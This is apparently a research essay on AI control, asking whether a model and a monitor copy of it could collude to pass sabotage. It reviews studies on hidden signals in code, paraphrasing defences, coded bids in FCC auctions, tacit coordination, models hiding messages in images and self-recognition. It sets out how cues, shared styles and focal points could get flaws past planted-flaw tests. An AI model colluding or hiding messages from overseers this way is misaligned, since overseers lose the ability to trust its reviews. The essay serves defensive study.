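Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, also tested rewritten code. They had 20 models write 50,000 server programs in JavaScript, then made several versions of each. One version had shortened, meaningless variable names, and another had gone through an obfuscator and then a tool that partly restored it. The table gives the accuracy of their own classifier on each version.

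| Version of the code | Five related OpenAI models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| Names shortened | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Obfuscated, then partly restored | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| Guessing | 20% | 5% |

(The abstract gives 88.5% for 20 models on the original code.) Another of their classifiers lost only one or two percentage points on 500 original programs written for new tasks, so it had not merely memorised the tasks. The researchers did not repeat this check on rewritten code.

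These results are consistent with the watermark experiments. A watermark detector looks for the exact pattern its key defines and fails when the tokens change. Tihanyi and colleagues trained classifiers on the rewritten code, so the classifiers could learn whatever clues remained. A monitor that has learned to read standardised code is closer to such a classifier than to a watermark detector with a fixed key.

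It is less clear which clues survive. Tihanyi and colleagues point to data flow, or which values in a program feed into which later calculations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two programs by the same model scored 0.40 for data flow on average, and two by different models scored 0.19. Grammatical structure separated models less well, at 0.59 against 0.43. But the gap for plain wording, 0.25 against 0.04, was as large as the gap for data flow. The comparison also covered only three models and doesn't show which clues the classifiers used. Shortening variable names leaves error messages and calls to outside libraries unchanged, and some of the classifiers' accuracy may come from those.

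A recognisable style can't serve as a cue if it appears in everything a model writes, because it doesn't distinguish the changes that the sender wants approved from the rest. It becomes dangerous if somebody else writes the overseers' planted flaws. If human engineers wrote the 50 flaws, for example, a monitor that recognised its own model's style could flag all 50 and approve every flaw written by its copy, even if the sender made no attempt to signal. Deleting comments and shortening names would not reliably prevent this. It would be better to have the sender's own model write the planted flaws, so that they have the same style as the sender's flaws.

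The classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled programs, and a monitor may not recognise its own model's style nearly as well. But their results show that much information about the author survives the kinds of rewriting that are easy to automate. Some of it probably comes from habits that a sender could vary on purpose, such as which library it calls, although nobody in these studies asked a model to do so.

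### Work without a standard form

Outside code, overseers have fewer rules to apply and no tests to run afterwards. A program can put a summary into plain type with uniform headings, but no agreed procedure turns two differently worded summaries of a report into the same text. The usual substitute is paraphrasing, in which a language model rewrites the text. Overseers then have to trust another model, and the paraphrase can change the meaning. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a paraphrasing tool changed a remark that offenders "just get probation" to say that they get a warning.

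Standardising a plan raises a further problem, because the choices that could carry a signal may be exactly the ones the monitor is supposed to judge. If a sender proposes five experiments and their order makes no difference, the overseers can sort them alphabetically and remove the 6.9 bits that the order could carry. But a reviewer still needs to see which experiments the sender picked, what it compared them with and when it planned to stop, since a saboteur could spoil the research through any of these decisions.

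Anwar and colleagues tested how well paraphrasing removes different kinds of signal. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and to accept or reject applicants based only on the summaries. In their artificial data, an applicant's nationality determined the decision, while finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. The summaries didn't mention nationality, but the researchers trained the model to reveal it through some other feature of the summary and to use that feature when deciding.

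They tried six such signals, one at a time. Two were in the formatting, such as the style of a list, and two were in the language, such as a preference for one of two synonyms. The other two were in the meaning. In one, the summary raised concerns that the application gave no reason to raise. In the other, it interpreted the same facts favourably or unfavourably.

An untrained copy of the model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each signal. In the gentle version, it was told to keep every detail and make the style uniform. In the aggressive version, it was told to break up any hidden signal in the formatting, wording or sentence structure while keeping the meaning. The table shows how often the trained model still made the right decision, with one figure for each signal.

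| Where the signal was | Original summary | Gentle paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Language | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

Gentle paraphrasing completely removed only one of the six signals. The formatting signal survived almost intact, although a simple program could have standardised the formatting perfectly. Aggressive paraphrasing worked much better on formatting and language, but a score of 38% is worse than guessing. This suggests that part of the signal survived in reverse, since a reader that swapped its answers would have been right 62% of the time. Scores in the 60s and 70s are also ambiguous, because a separate model that knew no secret code got 68% of decisions right on ordinary summaries.

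The signals in the meaning survived both versions because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. A better paraphraser would not help, since removing these signals would require changing what a reader learns about the applicant from the summary.

The aggressive version also damaged summaries. In a sample of 600, a model that compared each paraphrase with its original judged that 16% had lost or changed relevant content, against 3% for the gentle version. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses, and another changed twelve years in a job to "a decade and a half".

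Paraphrasing also biased the model's decisions in favour of applicants. Anwar and colleagues gave 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal to a model that had learned to decide from such summaries. Aggressive paraphrasing raised its accuracy from 71% to 74% on applications it should have accepted, but lowered it from 67% to 59% on those it should have rejected. The paraphrases had replaced precise figures with vague descriptions, and high expenses no longer stood out. If paraphrasing had the same effect on reports of sabotage or failed experiments, it would make an honest monitor more lenient.

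This makes it hard to use paraphrasing as a test for hidden signals. Anthropic has tried it on the reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.6, training one copy of the underlying base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then comparing how well they perform. Anwar and colleagues argue that neither outcome settles whether there was a signal. If the copies do equally well, there may have been no signal, or the paraphrase may have preserved one. If the copy trained on the paraphrase does worse, the paraphrase may have removed either a signal or useful content. Overseers who paraphrase a sender's work and watch for a change in the monitor's verdicts face the same ambiguity.

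A paraphraser can also expose a signal rather than remove it. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues studied a model that used code words while tracking a series of coin flips. They trained a small paraphraser, rewarding it more the closer a reader who didn't know the code words came to matching one who did, and penalising it if the paraphrase changed the knowing reader's answer. The paraphraser learned to put the hidden content into plain language, and the advantage of knowing the code almost vanished. This could in principle also work on signals carried by a text's meaning. But the researchers knew that one reader could decode the text, and their task had a checkable answer. Overseers would need a monitor that honestly revealed what it had read.

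The loan experiments are in some ways a hard test for paraphrasing. The researchers planted clear, reliable signals, whereas a signal that a model learned by itself in training might be noisier and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also leave a lot of room for interpretation. Anwar and colleagues expect mathematical reasoning to leave less, though even there the choice of which approach to try first could carry a signal. But the experiments tested each signal separately, and a model that used several at once would be harder to stop.

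### Coded bids in the spectrum auctions

In the 1990s, a regulator encountered both kinds of signal, one that a fixed form could remove and one that it couldn't. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services in 493 local markets. Bidding stayed open on all the licences at once, and after each round everyone could see who had bid what. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions, so a bidder could choose the last three digits at almost no cost. Each market had a number of at most three digits, so a bidder could put a market's number at the end of a bid.

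*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some bidders used this. US West and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. US West then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder. McLeod had to pay more to win Waterloo back, and the last three digits of US West's bid indicated that Rochester was the reason. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, US West did the same thing to it in another market, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

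Cramton and Schwartz found that only six of the 153 registered bidders regularly sent such signals, with or without coded digits. Those six won 476 licences, which covered about 40% of the spectrum on sale when weighted by population. On two of the three blocks of spectrum, they paid about $2.50 per resident, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Part of that difference came from one company, Sprint, which paid unusually high prices without signalling. After controlling for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimated that the six bidders paid about 36% less on those blocks.

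It is uncertain how much of the discount the signals caused. The government lost an estimated $12 million to $18 million on the licences that bidders won directly after a successful signal, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz suspect the larger effect came from the threat of retaliation, which could have kept rivals away from licences where nobody needed to signal. They stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that they make no claim about any bidder's intent.

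Standardising works well against cues like the coded digits, which had no bearing on the value of the bid. The FCC later removed them by restricting bids to fixed increments. But US West had also taken a licence away from McLeod, at least for a moment, and McLeod might have understood the message from that alone.

Bidders often retaliated without coded digits. Cramton and Schwartz identified 37 episodes of retaliation, 23 with coded digits and 14 without. The bidder won the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 and seven of the 14, or about half the time in each group. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small, episodes without digits were harder to find, and the researchers had to judge which ones to count. AT&T used coded digits early in the auction and then retaliated three times without them. Cramton and Schwartz concluded that retaliation would probably still work after the FCC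 changed its rules.

A retaliating bid resembles a sender's choice of experiments. The bid is a real offer for a licence, so the auctioneer can't delete it as it can delete spare digits. But overseers have an important advantage over the auctioneer, because bidders in this auction had 275 rounds to make a threat clear and see how a rival responded, whereas a monitor that starts afresh with each review sees a piece of work once.

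Later evidence is more encouraging than Cramton and Schwartz expected. In *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bajari and Yeo (2008) compared how often bidders retaliated or raised a price by more than they had to in four auctions from before and after the rule changes. They concluded that the new rules had probably made tacit collusion harder. But by then the FCC had introduced both anonymous bidding and a fixed menu of bids. A simple comparison of auctions years apart can't cleanly separate the effects of the two changes, and anonymity alone makes retaliation hard because bidders can't identify their rivals.

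## The case that two models must first agree on a code

McLeod could read the coded digits in US West's bids only because every bidder had the same list of market numbers. A sender and its monitor may have plenty of free choices that could carry a cue but no such list. Without one, they can't collude through a cue until they find a common code, which may be harder than finding a place to put the cue.

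### Why the monitor has to know the cue

Suppose that code changes have 1,000 features that could serve as a cue, and that each appears in one of every 1,000 honest changes. If the sender picks one feature and the monitor picks one at random, the chance that they match is 1 in 1,000. Otherwise, the monitor doesn't recognize the cue and flags the change as it would any other flawed change.

A monitor gains little by watching for many features at once. If it approves flawed code with any of 20 features, it has a 2% chance of recognising the sender's cue, but each of the overseers' 50 planted flaws also has about a 2% chance of containing one of those features by accident. The chance that the monitor approves at least one planted flaw, and so exposes itself, rises from 5% with one feature to about 63% with 20.

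A cue that the monitor misses can cost the sender a great deal, because people will then look at the flawed change. Let B be what the sender gains from an approval, L what it loses if the monitor flags the change, and p the chance that the monitor reads the cue correctly. Sabotage pays only if pB > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (B + L)

A sender that stands to lose nine times as much as it could gain has to be more than 90% sure that the monitor will understand. (A model that had picked up the habit in training, without weighing its chances, might try anyway.)

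Without the prisoners' key, each model can only try to guess which option the other would choose by default. The essay *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* points out that an eavesdropper can exploit this by asking each model to choose such an option and then impersonating the other. Overseers could test a monitor in much the same way. They could ask a separate copy of the monitor which cue it would expect, add that cue to flaws they plant, and see whether the monitor approves them.

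The obstacle disappears if the two models already have a code. In one experiment on collusion, AI blackjack players agreed on a code privately. Training two models together could also teach them a convention that neither stated.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

In 2022 the engineer Eric Drexler argued more broadly that designers can make collusion between AI systems fail, because it depends on conditions they control. He was answering the claim that superintelligent systems set to check one another would inevitably collude, which would make the checks worthless. He makes the same argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He doesn't discuss codes there, but several of his conditions affect whether two models could settle on one. The last column of the table applies these conditions to a model that reviews program code written by another copy of itself.

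| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | A copy reviewing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Two, so easier |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | One refusal ruins it, so harder |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Same model, so easier |
| Communication | Free exchange | Few, limited channels | Only through the code, so harder |
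| Repetition | Many rounds with visible actions | A single move | Harder if each review starts afresh |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Not shared | Largely common, so easier |

Drexler thinks the conditions that hinder collusion are practical and often useful for other reasons. A company that wants good answers would have several different systems propose solutions and several others criticise them. It would also use fixed models that treat each problem separately, because their results are more stable. Such models can't build up an understanding with each other over time. He concludes that several untrustworthy systems, suitably arranged, could improve safety.

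The argument is that some arrangements defeat collusion, so it should give little reassurance to a company that uses a copy of the model as its monitor. It does suggest that the company could add two monitors from other developers and require all three to approve each change. If each monitor had an independent 40% chance of reading the cue as intended, all three would do so about 6% of the time. But Drexler doesn't estimate how much any condition reduces collusion, and the chances would not be independent if the same cue stood out to all three models.

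A common reply to Drexler is that sufficiently capable systems wouldn't need prior contact because they would predict one another's choices. Experiments can partly answer whether today's models can do this, and economists had a way to study this kind of prediction long before language models existed.

### Focal points and the coordination index

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate without communicating, by choosing the option that stands out, called a focal point. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

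*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses Schelling's game of heads or tails to show how much coordination depends on labels. Two players win if they choose the same side of a coin, and people do well by choosing heads. If the players instead win by choosing different sides, they have no obvious way to win, although a theory that ignores labels treats the two games as equivalent. With n options, choosing at random guarantees a 1/n chance of a match, and no other strategy guarantees more. For the monitor, which has 1,000 features to choose from, that chance is one in 1,000. The two models can do better only if the same features stand out to both.

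The coordination index measures how well a group does this. If n players choose among several options, and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The index is the chance that two different players, picked at random, made the same choice. Suppose ten players choose among three options, and six choose the first, three the second and one the third. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of players, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 made the same choice, so the index is 36/90 = 0.4.

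With three options, chance alone would give an average of 0.33, so 0.4 is a poor result. The normalised index, which is the index multiplied by the number of options, is 1.2 here, where 1 is chance and 3 is complete agreement. If the same ten players had reached 0.4 with 1,000 options, the normalised index would be 400, which would be remarkable coordination. But the plain index is the one that matters to a sender, because it estimates p, the chance that the monitor is watching for the right cue.

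### Experiments on tacit coordination

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the same questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own set of 14 questions, and each question had a fixed list of answers. The players just picked an answer, guessed what a random partner would pick, or tried to match the partner's answer. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times for each of three orderings of the answers.

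The main results come from seven open models. When players just picked an option, the models agreed more than people did. This advantage shrank when players had to guess or match. The models were still competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to culture. People could draw on options with a shared cultural meaning, whereas the models relied more on answer order and on whichever option was in some sense central.

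Raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from low to medium or high did not help the models agree, and sometimes reduced agreement. gpt-oss-120b often produced an elaborate rationale and then chose the first answer on the list, which the researchers had shuffled. This is evidence against the idea that thinking harder about a partner is enough, although these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Choosing the first option fails when the two players see different orders, but it could work between a sender and a monitor, because the monitor reads the code in the order the sender wrote it.

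Agreement improved when the models came from the same family, whose answers vary less. Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans also helped, bringing them up to or above the human level in both cities. Asking for the most salient option had little effect. A short instruction can therefore improve agreement if both sides receive it, and a sender and monitor that work from the same company guidelines might get such a hint by accident.

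Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 models and a group of people open prompts, such as "name a city" or "name a letter of the alphabet". Some players only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another player, and the rest earned one for differing. The design separates two reasons why models give the same answer. In primary monoculture, they do so regardless of the reward, because they are alike. In strategic monoculture, their answers become more or less alike when the reward changes.

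The researchers found that when matching was rewarded, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly. Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy changed what it wrote in its reasoning, but on average had little effect on its choices. The copies' success at matching therefore seems to come more from their similarity than from knowing that they are copies.

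The 72% figure would be alarming for cues, but it does not apply to them directly because the sender's problem differs from both of these games. The sender needs a feature that honest work rarely contains but that the monitor would still pick, and the obvious choice is usually one that honest authors make too.

The closest evidence comes from models that were trying to differ from their copies. They often reasoned that they should name something obscure, yet they and their copies still named the same thing 27% of the time. Copies therefore seem to have similar ideas about which unusual option to choose. But a 27% chance of success is too low for the sender that needs 90%, and so is 72%. The models in these experiments were also given a question that told them what to coordinate on, whereas in code review nobody asks the sender and monitor to name a feature.

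### Hidden messages in images

The most direct challenge to this view came in October 2026 from four researchers in the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to draw ordinary-looking pictures that each hid one of 50 short messages. They let the model choose how to hide them, as Dellinger (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*. They then gave a screenshot of each picture to a new session of Fable and asked whether it contained a message and, if so, what it was. The new session did not have the drawing's source code, and the two sessions had not agreed on a scheme in advance.

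It recovered 39 of the 50 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 of Fable's messages, and Fable recovered 42 of the 50 that Astra hid, according to Clubic's *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*. The messages were in 15 languages.

Fable hid them using the same general method in 33 of the 50 images, so two images picked at random would both use that method about 43% of the time. Astra never used it when given the same instructions, but it still read 88% of Fable's images. The models didn't have to choose the same method because the reader could work it out from the image itself, by writing a program to measure the objects and then looking for one rule that explained them.

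Being a copy of the sender gave the reader no visible advantage either. The gap between 39 and 44 is small enough to be chance, and Astra may be better at this kind of analysis. But the result is a reason not to assume that a monitor from another developer couldn't read a sender's messages.

This is serious evidence against the strongest version of the view, that two models can't communicate secretly unless they have agreed on a code beforehand. It is weaker evidence when the signal is a one-bit cue. A model decoding a hidden sentence can tell it has found the right rule because the result is readable instead of gibberish. With a one-bit cue there is no such check, so a monitor that notices an odd feature in a program can't tell whether it means "let this pass" or nothing at all.

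A sender could avoid this by spelling out its request, but that takes many more bits. A simple code would need about 52 bits for the 11 letters of "Let this pass", at log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, per letter. A cue that appears in one honest change in 1,000 needs about ten. On the earlier estimates for graphics code, a 57-token function has far too little freedom to carry 52 bits. A 2,000-token change would have enough freedom if the sender could use a third of it without breaking the program or making the code look strange.

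A message that any capable reader can work out is also hard to hide from the overseers. They can ask a different model to look for messages, as Kezin and colleagues did. They can also watch what the monitor does, and a monitor that measures every object in a chart before approving it is easy to notice. Clubic quotes the researchers' own post as saying that the decoding is obvious to anyone who monitors the model's use of tools.

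The instructions also helped the models a lot, because the researchers told one to hide a message and asked the other whether there was one. Neither had to decide to communicate. Clubic reports that a member of the public had to ask very leading questions before Fable and Astra found the message in one of the images. A monitor would have to look for a message unprompted in every piece of work, and most of that work would contain none.

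### Whether the sender or the reader fails

When a hidden message doesn't get through, the sender may have failed to encode it or the reader may have failed to find it. Only the reader's failure can come from not knowing the code. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) separated the two failures in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. They gave a sender an ordinary task, such as offering travel advice, along with a message to hide and one of six encoding rules. The reader got the task, the text and the same rule. Three smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each wrote 400 texts under each rule, or 7,200 in all, and each tried to decode its own texts. A program given the original message then checked whether that message could be recovered from the text.

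In 168 cases, the reader missed a message that the program could reconstruct. The true number of these reader failures may be higher, because the program could recognise only certain patterns.

The rules specified how to transform a message, but most of them didn't specify how to work the result into prose, so the sender and reader had to guess that part of the code. 28% of Gemini's texts contained messages in patterns that weren't in the rules and that the researchers hadn't expected. Gemini could usually read these messages back. Under one rule, it recovered 331 of its 400 messages, although the researchers' original program had found none in the form they expected.

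The researchers gave all three models the same 158 texts, each with a message encoded in one of these unstated patterns. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, but GPT-5.4 mini recovered only 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. All three recovered nearly every message when the encoded version appeared openly in the text, so they understood the rules.

To find out what the weaker readers lacked, Tailor and colleagues explained to them how to extract the hidden symbols from 72 of Gemini's texts. Claude's score rose from 5 to 57, and GPT's from 16 to 30. Claude had therefore mainly been missing the unstated part of the code. When the researchers gave GPT the correct symbols, it reconstructed all 72 messages, so its remaining errors came from extracting the symbols.

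This is the best evidence here that a small gap in a shared code can stop a message. The reason Gemini managed without help is less clear. It may share unstated conventions with other copies of itself, which would be a problem for anyone who uses a copy as a monitor, or it may just be a better reader. Gemini wrote 153 of the 158 texts, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. A fairer test would need many texts in which another model had filled the gap in its own way.

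Senders failed too, especially when a rule fixed the exact position of each part of the message. GPT-5.4 mini followed one such rule completely in 210 of 400 texts and a stricter one in only 17. Under the stricter rule, 337 texts were too short to comply, so agreeing on a code didn't help in those cases.

Readers often corrected a sender's mistakes. Across the two rules that fixed the positions, they recovered 294 messages that the sender had placed incorrectly and missed 59 that it had placed correctly. They can recover misplaced messages because a message is usually a sensible word or phrase. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still gave the original in 44 cases and the altered version in four. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It apparently corrected the single-character changes as spelling mistakes.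 A one-bit cue has no spelling to correct, so if the sender places it wrongly or the monitor looks in the wrong place, the monitor can't use the rest of the text to correct the error.

### Where a common code would be easiest to find

If agreeing on a code is the main obstacle, the amount of free choice in a kind of work is a poor guide to the risk, and more choice may even mean less risk. A summary has so many natural wordings that few stand out, and two models could easily settle on different ones. Work with strong habits, such as tuning graphics code, offers fewer candidates, and a departure from those habits is easier to notice. The view based on entropy predicts more risk in prose than in such code. The agreement view allows for the opposite, at least for one-bit cues, although no experiment has yet compared the two directly.

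The same reasoning complicates partial standardising. Suppose a rewrite removes 990 of the 1,000 possible cues. A monitor that picks one of the rest at random has a one in ten chance of watching for the right cue, instead of one in 1,000. The overseers also benefit, because they can test each of the ten cues in some of their planted flaws, which they could hardly do with 1,000. But a company that standardised only partly and never ran that test could have made agreement easier.

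Two models don't need to agree on a code beforehand if the output has room for a message that explains itself. A large image, a long report or a big code change may have that room, as Fable's images did, but a short function or a yes-or-no answer does not. So if two models failed to collude over short functions, that would be weak evidence that the same two models couldn't collude through images.

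The reference points that two models share also vary by task. A software project has house rules and a history that both models can read, while a summary of a single document may give them little in common beyond the document and their training. Two copies of the same model always share their training, so a company can reduce the overlap only by using a different model or by giving the two models different background material.

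Finally, some kinds of work give the two models more contact. A reviewer often comments on a code change several times before approving it, and the author revises the code after each round. If both models can see the earlier comments, the sender can try a feature, see how the monitor reacts and try another, much as bidders learned from their rivals' replies. The models have no such opportunity when the monitor reads an experiment plan once and doesn't reply to the sender. A company can create the same conditions in code review by starting a new session for each round and withholding the monitor's comments from the sender, though the sender would then lose feedback that could help it fix honest mistakes.

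## Whether a monitor recognises and favours its own model's work

Two copies of a model write in the same style, which could act as a cue. If the monitor recognises that style and judges work written in it more leniently, the sender doesn't need to plant a signal or agree on a code with the monitor. Rewriting the work may do little to remove this cue, since outside classifiers can often identify the model that wrote a program even after a rewrite. But researchers still disagree about whether models can recognise their own text (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026).

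Recognition, leniency and collusion are different, and each can occur without the others. Recognition means that the monitor can tell that its own model wrote something. Leniency means that it judges this work less strictly than equally bad work by another author. Collusion means that it notices sabotage in the work and approves it anyway. A model might recognise its own code and still judge it strictly, or favour its own code because it finds the style clear, without knowing who wrote it.

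### Six ways of asking

The broadest test of recognition is *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026). They had 21 models from seven companies respond to 250 prompts in four domains: 50 articles to summarise, 100 prompts from people's conversations with chatbots, 50 questions on sensitive topics and 50 programming problems. The models then judged their own responses and each other's. Three models did this both with and without written reasoning, making 24 versions in all. Some ways of asking for the judgements were tested on only 18 or 13 of these versions.

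Four of the six prompt formats were about authorship. The model saw either two texts and had to pick its own, or one text and had to say whether it had written it. The texts either appeared in the user's message or were presented as replies the model had just written. The other two formats used almost the same wording, but the model had to say which text was better or whether a single text met its standards.

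Models recognised their own text best when the user's message contained two texts to choose between. In that setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked their own text at least about 80% of the time in every domain, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. With a single text, most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A pair gives a model twice as much text and lets it compare the two styles directly.

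The domain also mattered, but its effect differed between models. Most models that reasoned before answering did best on the sensitive questions. Summaries and conversations were the best domains for some models and the worst for others. When judging single texts, Claude Opus 4.1 did well in the other three domains but much less well on code, so testing it only on code would have underestimated how well it recognises its own summaries.

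### Models claim the better text

Some models did significantly worse than guessing. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite picked the other model's text more often than their own in several domains. A model that couldn't tell the texts apart would be right half the time, so these two must have been following some rule that tended to pick the wrong text.

Models seem to identify their own text by picking the better one, which doesn't require recognising anything about their own style. A strong model that does this will usually be right, because its text usually is better, and a weak model will usually be wrong.

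St. Amand and colleagues compared how often each model identified its own text as its own with how often it rated that text as better. When models judged pairs of texts, a linear relationship between the two measures accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in one of them (R² of 0.61 to 0.89), depending on the domain. When they judged single texts, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, partly because most scores were so close to 50% that there was little variation to explain.

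They also used ratings from the Arena leaderboard, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In the pair test with texts in the user's message, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points its rating was above its opponent's. They used the same analysis to estimate how accurate a model would be against an equally rated opponent, where quality should help much less. The table shows the averages.

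| Where the texts appeared | Pair of texts | Single text |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 60% | 54% |
| As the model's earlier replies | 60% | 52% |

Some recognition therefore seems to remain, but not much on average. Models differ a lot. With texts in the user's message, Qwen 3.0 80B drops from 78% on pairs to 51% on single texts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from 75% to 51%. Claude Opus 4.1 drops only from 72% to 62%, and GPT 4.1 does better on single texts (60%) than on pairs (53%).

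Even these estimates may partly reflect differences in quality. An Arena rating is an overall score, so a model with an average rating that writes excellent code could still identify its own programs by picking the better one. When St. Amand and colleagues looked only at opponents within 20 rating points, some models still did better than chance, but few comparisons were left, and many of those were between models from the same company.

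A monitor in code review normally sees one change at a time, so the results for single texts are the relevant ones. Suppose Claude Opus 4.1 approved every flawed change it identified as its own, and overseers tested it with 50 planted flaws written by an equally good model. An average accuracy of 62% could mean that it recognises 62% of its own changes and mistakes 38% of the other model's for its own. It would then approve about 19 of the planted flaws, which would expose it. But the same accuracy could also mean that it recognises 24% of its own changes and never mistakes the other model's for its own. It would then approve about a quarter of the sabotage and still get a perfect score on the test. Average accuracy can't distinguish these cases, for the same reason that a good AUROC can hide poor recall.

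A monitor that cannot recognise its own style could also use quality to tell planted flaws from the sender's. If a weaker model writes the planted flaws, they may be noticeably worse.

### Training models to recognise themselves

St. Amand and colleagues then trained three smaller models to pick out their own text, using at most 80 examples from each domain. They trained each model on pairs from one domain and tested it on the others. The table shows the change in accuracy on each domain, in percentage points, averaged over the training runs on the other domains.

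| Domain left out of training | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen 3.0 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +32 | +7 | −17 |
| Conversations | +15 | +30 | +18 |
| Sensitive questions | +54 | +22 | −28 |
| Code | 0 | −11 | +33 |

The average gain is about 13 points, so training in one domain tends to carry over to others. But this transfer is unreliable, especially for code, where Qwen was the only one of the three models to improve. Qwen also improved on conversations but got worse on the other two domains.

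Some of the large gains may come from models reversing their answers rather than recognising style better. Llama 3.1 8B began with accuracy well below 50% on the sensitive questions, and a model that is right 25% of the time would reach 75% if it gave the opposite answers. Training could have taught Llama to stop claiming the better text as its own.

The training also affected how two of the models judged quality. The researchers had each model rank its own answers and other models' answers to 805 instructions. After training on pairs of conversations, gpt-oss-20b on average ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training.

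St. Amand and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b to claim Qwen's text as its own, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim the text of the larger gpt-oss-120b, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. This is the most direct evidence that what a model takes to be its own work affects what it prefers. But the training also taught the models to choose a certain kind of text, and they may simply have carried that habit into the ranking task. The effect was largest when the training questions resembled that task. The researchers didn't check whether the new rankings were less accurate, so the result doesn't show that bad answers were ranked higher than they deserved.

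### Why another study found almost no recognition

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, came close to the opposite conclusion. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, made up of stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model then read all 2,000 texts and answered yes or no to whether it had written each one. In a separate test, it picked each text's author from a list of the ten models.

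In the yes-or-no test, the ten models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no. When picking from the list, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. They attributed 94% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models, which had written 40% of them.

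These results fit those of St. Amand and colleagues better than they seem to. Bai and colleagues showed models one text at a time, the format that St. Amand and colleagues found harder. Their models also appear to have followed a version of the quality rule, because their written reasoning often linked good writing to a few leading companies. In the pair tests, this rule helps strong models pick out their own text, since the better text is often theirs. When models choose from a list of ten names, it leads them to name the same two families in nearly all their guesses.

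Picking from a list also requires a model to know its own name. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" couldn't be a real model because OpenAI hadn't released it yet. When asked who it was, GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, said half the time that it was Claude. When a copy of a model reviews code, it only has to notice that the code looks like something it would write, which doesn't require knowing its name.

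The yes-or-no test has a different problem, because the score also depends on how willing a model is to claim a text. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that it was leaning towards "no" because it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. Bai and colleagues add that companies may have trained their models not to recognise themselves, to avoid an appearance of self-consciousness. St. Amand and colleagues told each model that it had written half the texts, which makes it easier to answer "yes". Their scoring also gives no credit for repeating the same answer every time.

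Models may also be better at identifying who wrote a text than tests without examples suggest. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four models had written each of 900 short political analyses. Its accuracy was 70% without examples, compared with 25% for guessing, and 99.6% after seeing 40 labelled examples. Llama 3.3 70B reached only 39% even with examples. Dietrich suggests that Claude's lead over Llama may come from self-recognition, but a general ability to tell styles apart seems more likely, because without examples Claude identified 97% of Gemini's texts and only 79% of its own.

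This matters for code review because a project's history records who made each change. A monitor that can read the history may have dozens of labelled examples of its own model's code, and a test without examples would then underestimate how well it can recognise that code.

### Reacting to a text without claiming it

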